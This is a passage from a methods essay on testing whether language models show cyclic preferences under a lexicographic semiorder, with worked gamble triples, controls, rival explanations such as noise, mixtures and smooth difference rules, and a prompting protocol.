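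An exchange rate between prize and chance cannot produce a cycle, because it gives every gamble a single score. In the critical triple, each step trades 50 cents of prize for 7 points of chance, so a chooser who accepts one step must also accept the other, and both at once. The chooser therefore ranks the gambles z, y, x if a point of chance is worth more than about 7.1 cents, and x, y, z if it is worth less. At exactly that rate, the chooser is indifferent between all three gambles, and any cycles are noise.

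The linear chooser in the table gives the same order as the threshold rule on all three controls, so orderly answers to the controls do not favour the threshold rule over the linear chooser. Only the critical triple separates the two. The controls are meant to detect a model that gives circular answers for some other reason.

The difference is clearest when the researcher raises y from 31% to 43% and leaves x and z unchanged. As y improves, the linear chooser ranks it last, then second, then first. The threshold rule also ranks y last at the start and first at the end, but in between it produces a cycle where the linear chooser has the order z, y, x.

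Before testing a model, a researcher can try the triples on simulated choosers. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, give equations for a linear chooser and a semiorder chooser. They used them to test how well machine learning recovers a choice rule from a set of choices, not to study cycles. Their linear chooser makes random errors, but their semiorder chooser chooses at random only when no difference is large enough to decide, so a fair trial would need to add the same errors to both.

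Suppose each simulated chooser gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. In one pass through the critical triple, the threshold chooser produces the predicted cycle with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The linear chooser must make two errors to produce that cycle, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. It is nine times as likely to produce the opposite cycle, because that takes only one error. A researcher who counted cycles without noting their direction would therefore see a much smaller difference between the two choosers.

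### Dominance checks

One option dominates another if it is better on both attributes. For example, a 44% chance of $5.00 dominates a 37% chance of $4.50. The threshold rule and the linear trade-off both pick the dominant option, whatever the threshold or exchange rate. A model that picks the dominated option may be misreading the numbers, ignoring the question or answering by position, so its cycles would be hard to interpret.

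Language models can pass this kind of check. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* included pairs of investment portfolios in which one had both a higher expected return and a lower risk. All twelve models scored at the ceiling, but a model passed a pair by giving the better portfolio even a slightly higher probability. A test for cycles needs a stricter standard, because a model that takes the dominated option 40% of the time is too erratic for a triple with small steps.

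It also helps to include pairs that differ on only one attribute, such as a 37% and a 30% chance of the same $4.50 prize. Tversky's rule doesn't predict a choice here, because the difference in chances is below the threshold and the prizes are equal. A model that reliably picks the 37% chance can evidently tell the two chances apart. If it still picks a 30% chance of $5.00 over a 37% chance of $4.50, it is choosing by prize despite detecting the 7-point difference. If it has no consistent preference even when the prizes are equal, a later cycle may come from failing to detect small differences.

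### Finding the threshold

The band rule is of little use without an estimate of ε. In Birnbaum and Bahra's chain of gambles that traded chance against prize, 116 of 136 participants had the same most common pattern in both presentation orders. For 76 of them, that pattern favored the better chance throughout; for 38, it favored the bigger prize throughout; and for only 2, it was a cycle. If the other 114 had thresholds at all, these lay outside the range from 4 to 16 points, so a critical triple built for a threshold of 10 would not have detected them.

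A calibration stage provides the estimate. It uses separate pairs of gambles, much as Tversky used one set of applicants to tailor the next.

The researcher fixes one gamble, for example a 32% chance of $5.20, and offers a second gamble with a smaller prize, $4.20, whose chance of winning rises from 33% to 52% over a series of questions. The model should choose the bigger prize at first and switch to the better chance at some point. If it last chooses the bigger prize at 42% and first chooses the better chance at 43%, its threshold is a difference of about 10 percentage points between the two chances. Asking every question takes longer than narrowing the range until the switch is found, but it shows whether the model switches back and forth, in which case it has no usable threshold.

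At this stage, a switch at 10 points could come from either rule, because a linear chooser who values a point at 10 cents also switches there when the prizes are a dollar apart. The researcher therefore repeats the series with different prize gaps. A linear chooser's switch point moves in proportion to the gap, while a fixed threshold stays at 10 points.

| Difference in prize | Switch point, threshold rule | Switch point, linear trade-off |
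|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 cents | 10 points | 5 points |
| $1.00 | 10 points | 10 points |

Two of these switch points are enough to predict whether a triple will cycle. In the worked triple, neighbouring gambles differ by 50 cents and the outer gambles by a dollar. Let g₁ be the switch point for a 50-cent difference and g₂ the switch point for a dollar. If the model's choices depend only on the two gaps, the neighbouring pairs go to the bigger prize when δ is below g₁, and the outer pair goes to the better chance when 2δ is above g₂. A cycle therefore requires

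g₂/2 < δ < g₁.

With a fixed threshold, g₁ and g₂ both equal ε, and the band is the same as before apart from its upper end point. With a linear trade-off, g₂ is twice g₁, so no value of δ fits. A cycle is also possible if the switch point increases from g₁ to g₂ but less than doubles. For example, if g₁ is 8 points and g₂ is 12, a step of 7 still works. This is why some smooth rules pass the same controls as the threshold rule.

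The idea of varying the second attribute comes from a principle Birnbaum called priority dominance. Under a strict semiorder, once the first attribute has settled a choice, no change in the other attributes can reverse it. A chooser with a threshold of 10 points who takes a 42% chance of $4.50 over a 30% chance of $5.00 would have to make the same choice if the $5.00 became $500. Birnbaum found that people systematically violate this principle, and a language model would probably violate it too with prizes that extreme. But the design only requires the switch point to stay roughly the same over the range of prizes in the triple.

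Some choosers may not have a fixed threshold. Birnbaum and Bahra gave each participant several sets of gambles that shared the same values, so that they could use a threshold found in one set to predict choices in another. In one set, the gamble with the higher smaller prize had a lower chance of the larger prize. One participant ignored a $4 difference in the smaller prize but not a $16 difference, and cycled in 20 of 30 presentations. In another set, the gamble with the higher smaller prize had a lower larger prize instead. There the same participant usually chose based on the $4 difference, and so ranked the gambles without a cycle. No fixed threshold fits both sets. Of the 136 participants, only one cycled in two sets in a way that a single semiorder could explain, and that person's choices violated another of the semiorder's predictions.

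A person's threshold may also differ across parts of the scale, as Tversky warned. Guo compared rules based on differences with rules based on ratios. Under a ratio rule, going from 30% to 40% counts as much as going from 42% to 56%. Researchers can tell the two kinds of rule apart by repeating the series from a lower and a higher starting chance. With a ratio threshold of four thirds, the worked critical triple still cycles, and the compressed and moved-middle controls keep their predicted orders. The stretched control's order changes from z, y, x to y, z, x, because 54% is less than four thirds of 42%, so the option with the bigger prize wins between y and z.

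Published work on language models has covered parts of this procedure. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* compared a reference portfolio with others along a path from a worse portfolio to a better one, and looked for a point where the model's preference switched. Every model had such a point where the test could be applied. But the test does not give a threshold, because it checked only that a switch existed and both attributes could change along the path.

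The same study also fitted a single score to each model's choices, equal to the expected return minus a penalty for risk. For the seven open-weight models, whose internal scores the researchers could read directly, this fitted score accounted for 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly the model favoured one portfolio over the other. This suggests that many models trade attributes off rather than apply a threshold, at least for investments. However, a good overall fit could hide a threshold that affects only close pairs, and the researchers chose their pairs to measure the trade-off precisely.

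*Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of the Llama language model on three sets of gambles based on Tversky's and two other sets. These sets vary the spacing, so they include something like a stretched control. A tailored design would also estimate each model's own threshold and use it to predict which triples that model should cycle on. If calibration finds no stable switch point, or one that moves in full proportion, the researcher should predict that the model will not cycle, but still test it on the same triples.

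### From gambles to draft replies

Choices between small gambles reveal little about what a model cares about. A developer would learn more from options that set two of the model's own values, such as accuracy and helpfulness, against each other. The lexicographic semiorder rule carries over easily to these options, because *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) defines it for any list of numerical criteria, not only chances and prizes.

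In the proposed version, a user has asked ten questions about a trip to Japan, and the model chooses which of two draft replies to send. Draft x answers nine of the questions, y answers seven and z answers five, but x is the least accurate and z the most accurate. The hypothesis is that the model puts accuracy first but ignores small differences in it. The table shows two ways of setting the accuracy of the drafts. The middle column is for a model with a threshold of 10 percentage points, and the last column is for a model that overlooks a difference of two errors but not of three.

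| Triple | Stated accuracy of x, y, z | Errors placed in x, y, z | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 70%, 77%, 84% | 8, 6, 4 | cycle |
| Compressed | 70%, 74%, 78% | 8, 7, 6 | x, y, z |
| Stretched | 70%, 82%, 94% | 8, 5, 2 | z, y, x |
| Moved middle | 70%, 71%, 84% | 8, 7, 4 | z, x, y |

With stated scores, the prompt tells the model what share of each draft's factual statements a checker confirmed and how many questions the draft answers. The researcher controls the spacing exactly, and the calibration works as it does for gambles. However, accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If x had started at 80%, the stretched control would have needed a draft with 104% accuracy.

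The drawback is that the model may only be comparing numbers. It never has to notice an error or decide whether an answer is useful, and it might treat the numbers the same way if they described cars. A researcher can test this by giving the same numbers neutral labels. If the switch point stays the same, the choices have little to do with accuracy or helpfulness. The wording also matters, because a prompt that describes the accuracy scores as imprecise would itself suggest ignoring small differences.

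In the other version, the model reads the drafts and judges their qualities itself. The drafts have about the same length and the same number of factual statements, and the researcher makes some of those statements false. This is closer to the judgements a model makes in normal use, but the researcher loses exact control of the spacing. The model may miss an error, or may treat a wrong visa rule as far worse than a wrong museum closing time. The researcher can also adjust the spacing only by whole errors, which is coarse. The critical triple in the table works only if the model ignores two errors but not four, and the controls work only if it reacts to three.

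The two qualities may also overlap. A model could reasonably rate a reply with wrong train times as unhelpful, however many questions it answers. Helpfulness would then include accuracy, and the model might no longer rate draft x as the most helpful.

The researcher can check for these problems by asking about one quality at a time, on separate occasions. When asked only which draft is more accurate, the model should choose z over y, y over x, and z over x. When asked only which is more helpful, it should give the reverse order. If it passes both checks and still chooses x over y when asked which to send, it chose x for its helpfulness despite detecting that y is more accurate. If it fails the first check, a cycle could mean that it missed some of the errors.

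The threshold and the order of the criteria have to be calibrated from the model's choices, ideally between drafts on a topic that the final test does not use. Asking the model which value it puts first cannot replace this calibration. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' reported values did not predict their later judgements.

The two versions may also encourage different ways of choosing. Tversky suggested that people are more likely to compare options attribute by attribute when the display is organised that way, and more likely to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time. Stated scores resemble the first kind of display and complete drafts the second. If his suggestion applies to language models, cycles should be more common with stated scores, even though complete drafts better test the model's values. A cycle that appears only with stated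 scores would then be weak evidence about how the model chooses between real replies.

Existing work, such as Wasson and colleagues' study of moral choices, is far from this design. Their descriptions covered seven moral principles and were grouped into six bands by people's severity ratings. Each description involved one main principle, so no two attributes changed in opposite directions in small steps, and there was no basis for predicting a cycle in a particular triple. To build a triple with a predicted cycle, a researcher could describe options that each involve two violations, such as an injury and a betrayal, and make one more severe as the other becomes less so. The severity ratings would have to come from the model's own comparisons, because people's ratings might differ from the model's.

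Their results also suggest testing each set of options separately. When they averaged each model's answers over all the bands and both presentation orders, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent moral ranking, but the averaged rankings did not match those from the individual sets. Averaging over several topics could hide a cycle in the same way. For example, a question about the trip to Japan and one about medicines might have different thresholds, so the critical triple for one could be a control for the other.

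## What else could produce the same cycle?

Suppose a model gives circular answers to the worked triple and the predicted rankings on all three controls. The triple is a 30% chance of $5.00 (x), a 37% chance of $4.50 (y) and a 44% chance of $4.00 (z). A lexicographic semiorder with a threshold of 10 percentage points would produce this result, but other ways of choosing could produce some or all of it. The model might have a single ranking and make random errors, or switch between several rankings. It might consider both attributes every time but give large differences extra weight. It might also treat nearby numbers as equal and then score the gambles in the ordinary way, in which case a model with only one criterion would cycle.

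### One ranking plus noise

The simplest rival explanation is that each option has a fixed score, random noise shifts the scores in each comparison, and the model picks the option with the higher shifted score. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that a model choosing this way never violates weak stochastic transitivity if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The difference between two noise terms is then as likely to be positive as negative, so the option with the higher fixed score wins more than half the time. The majority choices therefore follow the fixed scores and cannot form a cycle.

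Single passes through a triple can still come out circular. The Bradley–Terry model, a common version of this account, gives each option a positive strength and sets the probability of choosing x over y at X/(X + Y), where X and Y are the two strengths. If the answers are independent, one pass produces the predicted cycle with probability

X/(X + Y) × Y/(Y + Z) × Z/(Z + X).

The probability of the opposite cycle has the same three denominators and the same three numerators in a different order, so the two cycles are equally likely. Neither can have a probability above one in eight. A clear surplus of cycles in the predicted direction therefore counts against this model, whatever the strengths are.

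Noise should also make the linear chooser who values a percentage point of chance at 10 cents cycle more on the compressed control than on the critical triple, while the semiorder predicts the reverse. This chooser's scores are 10 apart in the compressed control and 20 apart in the critical triple, and noise produces cycles more often when scores are closer.

There is an exception when the noise differs between options. Suppose x scores 2, 4 or 9, y scores 1, 6 or 8, and z scores 3, 5 or 7, with each option's three scores equally likely. All three options average 5, but x beats y in five of the nine possible combinations, y beats z in five, and z beats x in five. One noisy score can therefore produce a real majority cycle without a second criterion.

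Such cycles are always weak when the noise is independent. Makhijani and Ugander cite a mathematical limit of (√5 − 1)/2, or about 62%, on the probability of the least likely of the three choices in the cycle. The noise must also be lopsided for at least some of the options. If it is symmetric around each score, the higher-scoring option is still chosen most of the time, even when some options are much noisier than others.

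### A mixture of orderings

A model that switches between rankings can make each choice in the cycle more likely. As Regenwetter and colleagues pointed out for people, using the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y equally often gives each of the three choices a probability of two thirds.

However, a mixture can only go so far. Every ranking agrees with one or two of those choices but never with all three, so the total of their probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality:

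1 ≤ P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2.

In the mixture of three rankings, the probabilities of the three choices in the cycle add up to exactly 2, the highest total any mixture of rankings can reach. A chooser with a semiorder makes all three choices unless it errs. If it errs in 10% of answers, each probability is 0.9 and the total is 2.7. The total falls as errors become more common. If the chooser errs a third of the time, each probability is two thirds, and the percentages for the three pairs match the mixture's.

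A total above 2 is not enough, because errors may be more common on some pairs than on others. Suppose a model always ranks the options x, y, z and makes no mistakes on neighbouring pairs, but position bias or some other problem makes it choose z over x 30% of the time. Its total is 2.3, even though its majority choices follow its ranking. Requiring a majority for each of the three choices as well solves this problem. If errors affect fewer than half the answers to each question and are equally common under every ranking, they pull any probability above one half down towards one half. When all three choices have majorities, such errors can only lower a mixture's total, so a majority cycle with a total above 2 rules out a mixture with such errors.

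A mixture of rankings can produce a majority cycle only if some of them put y first or last. The most natural reason for a model to switch rankings is that it is unsure how much a point of chance is worth, which never produces such a ranking on an evenly spaced triple. Every fixed exchange rate ranks the triple either x, y, z or z, y, x, apart from ties. If the model uses the order x, y, z with probability w, it chooses x over y and y over z with probability w, and z over x with probability 1 − w. These probabilities cannot all be above one half.

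A mixture of rankings makes no definite prediction about the controls. Some mixture can reproduce any total between 1 and 2 on any single triple, so a weak cycle is as compatible with this account on a control as on the critical triple. If a model's cycles appear only where the semiorder predicts them, a mixture can fit that pattern but does not explain it.

The timing of the switches gives a further test. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), Birnbaum contrasts two assumptions about when preferences change. Regenwetter and colleagues assumed that a person draws a new ranking for every choice. Birnbaum and Gutierrez assumed that a person's true preferences stay the same within a block of trials and that any switches within the block are random errors.

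For a language model, a block could be a single conversation. If the model draws one of the three rankings at the start of each conversation and keeps it, the pooled answers will form a cycle, but no single conversation will contain one except by error. If it draws a new ranking for each answer, 8 in 27 passes (30%) will show the predicted cycle and 1 in 27 (4%) will show the opposite one. A semiorder chooser with 10% errors showed the predicted cycle in 73% of passes. Researchers can't count the cycles within conversations or passes if they keep only the percentages for each pair.

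### Evidence that language models switch between orderings

The main evidence for mixtures in language models comes from Chawla and colleagues, who tested seven open-weight models on four tasks. In two tasks with no correct answer, the models chose the funnier of two jokes or which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The people came from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on human moral judgements. In two factual tasks, the models judged which of two US cities has more people or which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs. The researchers varied the wording, presented every pair in both orders and labelled the options with random letters.

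They first tested whether any single noisy ranking could explain the answers, using strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition than the weak version. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) illustrates the difference with a chooser who takes i over j 60% of the time and j over k 80% of the time. Strong transitivity requires the chooser to take i over k at least about 80% of the time, while weak transitivity requires only a majority. A chooser with one ranking and the same noise on every item must meet the strong condition, because the score gap between i and k is at least as wide as the gap between i and j or between j and k.

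Chawla and colleagues measured how far each model fell short of the strong condition, averaged over all triples. Chance alone produces some shortfall, so they needed a baseline. They ranked the items by how often each one won and fitted a curve in which the higher-ranked item's probability of winning never falls as the gap between two items widens. They left the shape of the curve otherwise open, so the test does not depend on a particular formula for the noise. They then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve and compared the simulated shortfalls with the measured one.

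The models' shortfalls were larger than the baseline in nearly every combination of model and task. This was also true within each wording and each order of presentation, so neither pooling across prompts nor position bias explains the result. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

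The typical excess shortfall was about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With this many comparisons, even a negligible departure is statistically significant.

Preferences can also violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle. Chawla and colleagues adapted their test's baseline from the work of Rahul Singh and Ori Davidov, who treat the strength of each preference as a ranking component plus a circular component. Their paper *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) shows that the circular component can be large enough to break strong transitivity but too small to reverse any choice. For example, i may beat j by 2 units and j may beat k by 2, while i beats k by only 1. The preference between i and k is then too weak for strong transitivity, but the ranking is still i,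 j, k.

Unequal noise can have the same effect. Suppose x has an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while y and z have averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3. With normal noise, x beats y 69% of the time, y beats z 99% of the time, and x beats z 84% of the time. Strong transitivity would require x to beat z at least 99% of the time. Chawla and colleagues' test is therefore evidence against a single ranking with equal noise on every item, but not against the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, in which each outcome has its own variance.

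Chawla and colleagues next fitted mixture models, in which each answer either comes from one of up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores or is a coin flip. They summarised each fit as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering accounts for everything and 5 if five orderings have equal weight. The table gives their results, with asterisks marking fits that did not converge properly.

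| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

In 19 of the 28 cases, the fit clearly used more than one ordering. The researchers also tested the mixture of orderings on held-out pairs, and it usually predicted the answers at least as well as a single ordering did. It helped most on the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

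Some of the orderings on the moral dilemmas are easy to interpret. People's answers split into three orderings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favors doctors, executives and other high-status people. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering, which resembled the largest human one. Gemma 3 12B had two orderings, neither of which matched either of these human ones.

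The factual tasks show that a model can have several orderings without having several values. Cities have only one correct order by population, yet four of the seven models had at least two effective orderings. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main ordering but third in two others, which together had 41% of the weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, meaning that the model is persistently unsure about particular items. A model could be unsure in the same way about a gamble or a draft reply, and the resulting mixture of orderings would not be evidence of competing criteria.

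A mixture does not explain every case. OLMo 3 7B had one of the larger shortfalls on half-lives, nearly 8 points above the baseline, but the fitted mixture had only one ordering. A single Bradley–Terry ordering always satisfies strong transitivity, even with coin flips added, so something else must have caused that shortfall. Effective numbers near 5 are also hard to trust, because five was the maximum and the method recovered five orderings less well than four in simulations. The researchers add that they cannot separate several orderings from noise correlated between items, and that nobody has validated the orderings independently. Wasson and colleagues, using a different method, rarely found mixtures in models' moral choices.

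Chawla and colleagues cite Tversky for another known source of cycles, comparison on several attributes, but they did not fit a rule of that kind or use triples with small opposing steps. Their results make a mixture a serious rival explanation for any cycle with a total of 2 or less, but do not show what would happen on a critical triple.

### Smooth rules that compare attribute by attribute

A cycle with a total well above 2 rules out the mixture, but it doesn't establish a threshold. Tversky described a broader family of rules, the additive difference model, in which the chooser compares two options on one attribute at a time, transforms each difference and adds up the results. With two attributes, the chooser takes x over y when

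φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) > 0.

Here u₁ and u₂ give the subjective value of each attribute, and φ₁ and φ₂ convert differences into advantages or disadvantages. Both φ functions increase smoothly, and reversing a difference reverses the sign of the result. If both are straight lines, the rule becomes a linear trade-off that gives each option a single score. The lexicographic semiorder is a limiting case, in which φ₁ is zero up to the threshold and then jumps.

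Tversky's everyday example is a person buying a car for $2,089. Power steering raises the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible, as do $47 for a radio and $64 for power brakes. After several more such steps, the price is $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the original car, because the extras together are not worth $504. This can happen even if the buyer considered every price, as long as a large price difference counts for more than the sum of the small differences that make it up.

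The same thing can happen with the worked triple. A chooser might square the difference in chance, in percentage points, and compare it with 120 times the difference in prize, in dollars. A 50-cent difference then counts for 60 and a one-dollar difference for 120.

| Triple | x and y (against 60) | y and z (against 60) | x and z (against 120) | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 7² = 49 | 7² = 49 | 14² = 196 | cycle |
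| Compressed | 4² = 16 | 4² = 16 | 8² = 64 | x, y, z |
| Stretched | 12² = 144 | 12² = 144 | 24² = 576 | z, y, x |
| Moved middle | 1² = 1 | 13² = 169 | 14² = 196 | z, x, y |

The chooser picks the bigger prize whenever the square is smaller than the number at the top of its column. It has no threshold and uses both attributes in every choice, yet it cycles on the critical triple and gives the predicted ranking on every control.

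The cycle arises because a difference in points counts by its square, while a difference in money counts in proportion to its size. A difference of about 7.7 points balances 50 cents, since both count for about 60. Doubling both differences upsets the balance, because 15.5 points count for about 240 and a dollar for only 120. The chooser can therefore be indifferent to each of two steps but clearly favour the two combined.

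Tversky proved a general theorem about when this can be avoided:

- With two attributes, choices are always transitive if and only if the two difference functions have the same shape apart from a change of unit, so that φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive number t.
- With three or more attributes, choices are always transitive if and only if every difference function is a straight line.

With two attributes, a chooser can square both differences without ever cycling, because comparing the squares gives the same answer as comparing the original differences. With three attributes, squaring can produce a cycle. Suppose applicant x scores (3, 1, 0) on three qualities, y scores (0, 3, 2) and z scores (2, 0, 4). For each pair, an employer squares the differences and picks the applicant whose squared advantages have the larger sum. The employer picks x over y, because 3² = 9 is more than 2² + 2² =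 8, and y over z by the same sums. But the employer also picks z over x, because 4² = 16 is more than 1² + 1² = 2, which completes the cycle.

The theorem covers the whole range of possible options, so a curved function guarantees that a cycle exists somewhere, but not that any particular triple will show it. Tversky warned that such cycles could be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the functions. The theorem still matters for tests with draft replies, because drafts that differ in tone, accuracy and helpfulness have three attributes, and a curve in how the model treats any one of them is enough to allow cycles.

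Smooth rules fitted most of the people who cycled on Tversky's gambles better than a threshold did. Ranyard and colleagues used a version in which the log-odds of choosing the bigger prize fall by a fixed amount with each step between the gambles. For the student whose choices matched all ten predictions, the fitted probabilities of choosing the bigger prize are 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% for gaps of one to four steps. On the triple ACE, where the gaps are two, two and four steps, the probabilities of the three choices that form the cycle add up to 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.80, or about 2.08, so a smooth rule can also exceed the limit for mixtures.

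A researcher can separate the smooth rule from the semiorder by keeping the chances fixed and changing the prizes. If the step between prizes rises from 50 to 83 cents, the prizes are $5.00, $4.17 and $3.34. The semiorder chooser still cycles, because it ignores a 7-point difference in chance and acts on a 14-point one. For the smooth chooser, the difference in prize now outweighs the difference in chance in every pair, by 99.6 to 49 for neighbouring options and by 199.2 to 196 for the outer two. It therefore always picks the bigger prize, which gives the order x, y, z. The outer comparison is so close that a noisy chooser would be nearly indifferent between x and z. A step of one dollar gives a clearer result, with 240 against 196.

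Smaller prize steps also separate the two rules. With 25-cent steps, the difference between neighbouring prizes counts for only 30, against 49 for the difference in chance, so the smooth chooser always takes the better chance and ranks the options z, y, x. The semiorder chooser still cycles if it notices a 25-cent difference. Among whole-cent prize steps, the smooth rule cycles only for those from 41 to 81 cents.

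A researcher who prefers to keep the prizes fixed can vary y's chance instead. Among whole percentages, the smooth rule predicts a cycle only at 37%, whereas the semiorder predicts one from 34% to 40%.

None of these tests can exclude every smooth rule. If the chooser raises the difference in chance to the power k instead of squaring it, the largest prize step that produces a cycle is 2ᵏ⁻¹ times the smallest. That ratio is 2 for squares and 8 for fourth powers, so a chooser that uses fourth powers could cycle at all of the prize steps of 25, 50 and 83 cents. As k increases, the rule becomes more like a threshold, and at some point the difference no longer matters in practice. It is easier to tell whether k is above or below 1. If k is below 1, small differences count for relatively more, and any cycle runs the opposite way: y over x, z over y, and x over z.

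### Rounding before scoring

A chooser that gives each option a single score can also produce a cycle if it simplifies the numbers first. Ranyard and colleagues note that Daniel Kahneman and Tversky later explained the 1969 cycles as the result of editing, in which people discard small differences before they evaluate the gambles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez suggested something similar for pie charts that look alike.

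Whether rounding produces a cycle depends on how the chooser rounds. If a model rounds every chance to the nearest 10%, whichever gambles it is comparing, the chances in the critical triple become 30%, 40% and 40%. Each gamble still has one score, so the model has a ranking and cannot cycle. It ranks y first, because y now has the same chance as z and a bigger prize.

Rounding produces a cycle only if it depends on the pair being compared. Suppose the model treats two chances within 10 points as equal, and otherwise values each point at 10 cents. It treats 30% and 37% as equal, so it chooses x over y for the bigger prize, and it chooses y over z for the same reason. But 30% and 44% are too far apart to count as equal, so it scores x at 800 and z at 840 and chooses z. On the controls, it gives the same three rankings as the semiorder. The total can approach 3, so the triangle inequality does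 not rule out this account either.

When the semiorder chooser notices a gap in chance, it goes by chance alone, while the rounding chooser still takes the prize into account. With prize steps of 83 cents, the rounding chooser scores z at 334 + 440 = 774 and x at 800, so x wins and the cycle disappears. With steps of 25 cents, its cycle remains, because neighbouring chances still look equal and z now scores 890. The smooth rule has no cycle at either step, so the two changes together distinguish all three choosers.

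The right prize step depends on the exchange rate between chance and money. If each percentage point were worth 20 cents to the rounding chooser, it would keep cycling until the step exceeded $1.40. A researcher can estimate the rate from pairs whose chances are far apart. The pairs that differ only in chance provide another check, since a reliable preference for 37% over 30% at the same prize is evidence against rounding.

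A related possibility is that the model simplifies some pairs and not others because some are easier to understand. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, tested this in people with three gambles:

- A offers a 90% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $14 and a 5% chance of $12.
- B offers a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12.
- C offers an 85% chance of $96, a 5% chance of $90 and a 10% chance of $12.

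A is better than B, and B is better than C. But in earlier experiments about 70% of undergraduates chose C over A, apparently because C lists two large prizes and A lists two small ones. If people recognise the better gamble in the two simpler pairs but miss it in the harder one, they will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Birnbaum and colleagues estimated error rates from repeated choices, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez had done. Many participants again chose C over A, but very few, if any, truly had the cycle. In earlier studies, the cycle was rare partly because many people also chose the worse gamble in one of the simpler pairs. The experiment shows that a plausible cause of cycles may produce almost none. Researchers can't assume without testing that a language model rounds numbers or simplifies pairs in this way, or that it has a threshold.

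### What each account predicts

The table compares the accounts on the worked triple, its three controls and the two versions with different prizes. "As designed" means x, y, z on the compressed control; z, y, x on the stretched one; and z, x, y on the one with the moved middle. In both the single ranking and the rounding account, a point of chance is worth 10 cents. The smooth rule is the one with squares. Except for the mixture, the entries describe majority choices over many repetitions. The last column shows whether a majority cycle can have a total above 2.

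| Account | Critical triple | Controls | 25-cent prize steps | 83-cent prize steps | Cycle with total above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic semiorder | cycle | as designed | cycle | cycle | yes |
| One ranking plus equal noise | z, y, x | as designed | z, y, x | x, y, z | no |
| Mixture of orderings | ranking or weak cycle | ranking or weak cycle | ranking or weak cycle | ranking or weak cycle | no |
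| Smooth additive difference rule | cycle | as designed | z, y, x | x, y, z | yes |
| Rounding by pair, then one score | cycle | as designed | cycle | x, y, z | yes |

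## How should choices be collected from a language model?

The accounts in that table predict how a model chooses between two options. The model's answer can also depend on the order and labels of the options and on the prompt's wording and number format, so the protocol below fixes or varies each of these. Researchers have used most of its steps separately, but the combination is a proposal.

### One pair, one conversation

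The researcher asks about one pair at a time and starts a new conversation for every question, with any memory feature switched off. A model that could see its earlier answers might make the next one consistent with them, which would hide a cycle. The economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster kept their questions separate in their portfolio study, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. x, y and z should also not appear in the same question. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other shifted in every model.

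A question about y and z from the worked triple could read: "Option A is a 37% chance of winning $4.50. Option B is a 44% chance of winning $4.00. Which do you choose? Reply with A or B only." This wording doesn't give the model a goal. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) told models to maximise their monetary gain in some gamble tests. That instruction would spoil a test for cycles because it gives the model a single criterion for choosing.

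If the prompt assigns the model a role, the role should stay the same throughout. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends this because answers given in different roles may not agree. It also cites a finding that expert personas, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made models' budget choices less consistent.

Labels should be neutral and independent of position, which a researcher can achieve by assigning letters at random. For their main results, Buchanan and Foster always called the first option A, so a preference for the first position would look the same as a preference for the letter A. They found no meaningful difference when they used randomly selected labels instead.

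The wording of a prompt can change a model's choices. Buchanan and Foster gave the seven open-weight models a conversational prompt, a compact list and a rephrased version that used "select" instead of "choose". With the compact list, the share of Ministral 3 8B's triads that passed their transitivity test fell from 99% to 89%, and its estimated aversion to risk fell by more than half. Pooling answers from prompts like these could create a mixture of orderings that no single prompt produces, so each wording needs its own calibration and analysis. The same applies to number formats, such as "37%" and "37 in 100", and to whether the chance or the prize comes first in the sentence.

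The worked triple and its three controls contain 11 different pairs, because the critical triple and the moved-middle control share the pair x and z. Each pair appears in two orders, three wordings and two number formats, which makes 132 prompts.

When every question starts a new conversation, the model has no access to earlier questions, so filler pairs like Tversky's do not help disguise the design. They are still useful as checks, and should include the dominance and single-attribute pairs described earlier and some pairs that offer the same gamble twice.

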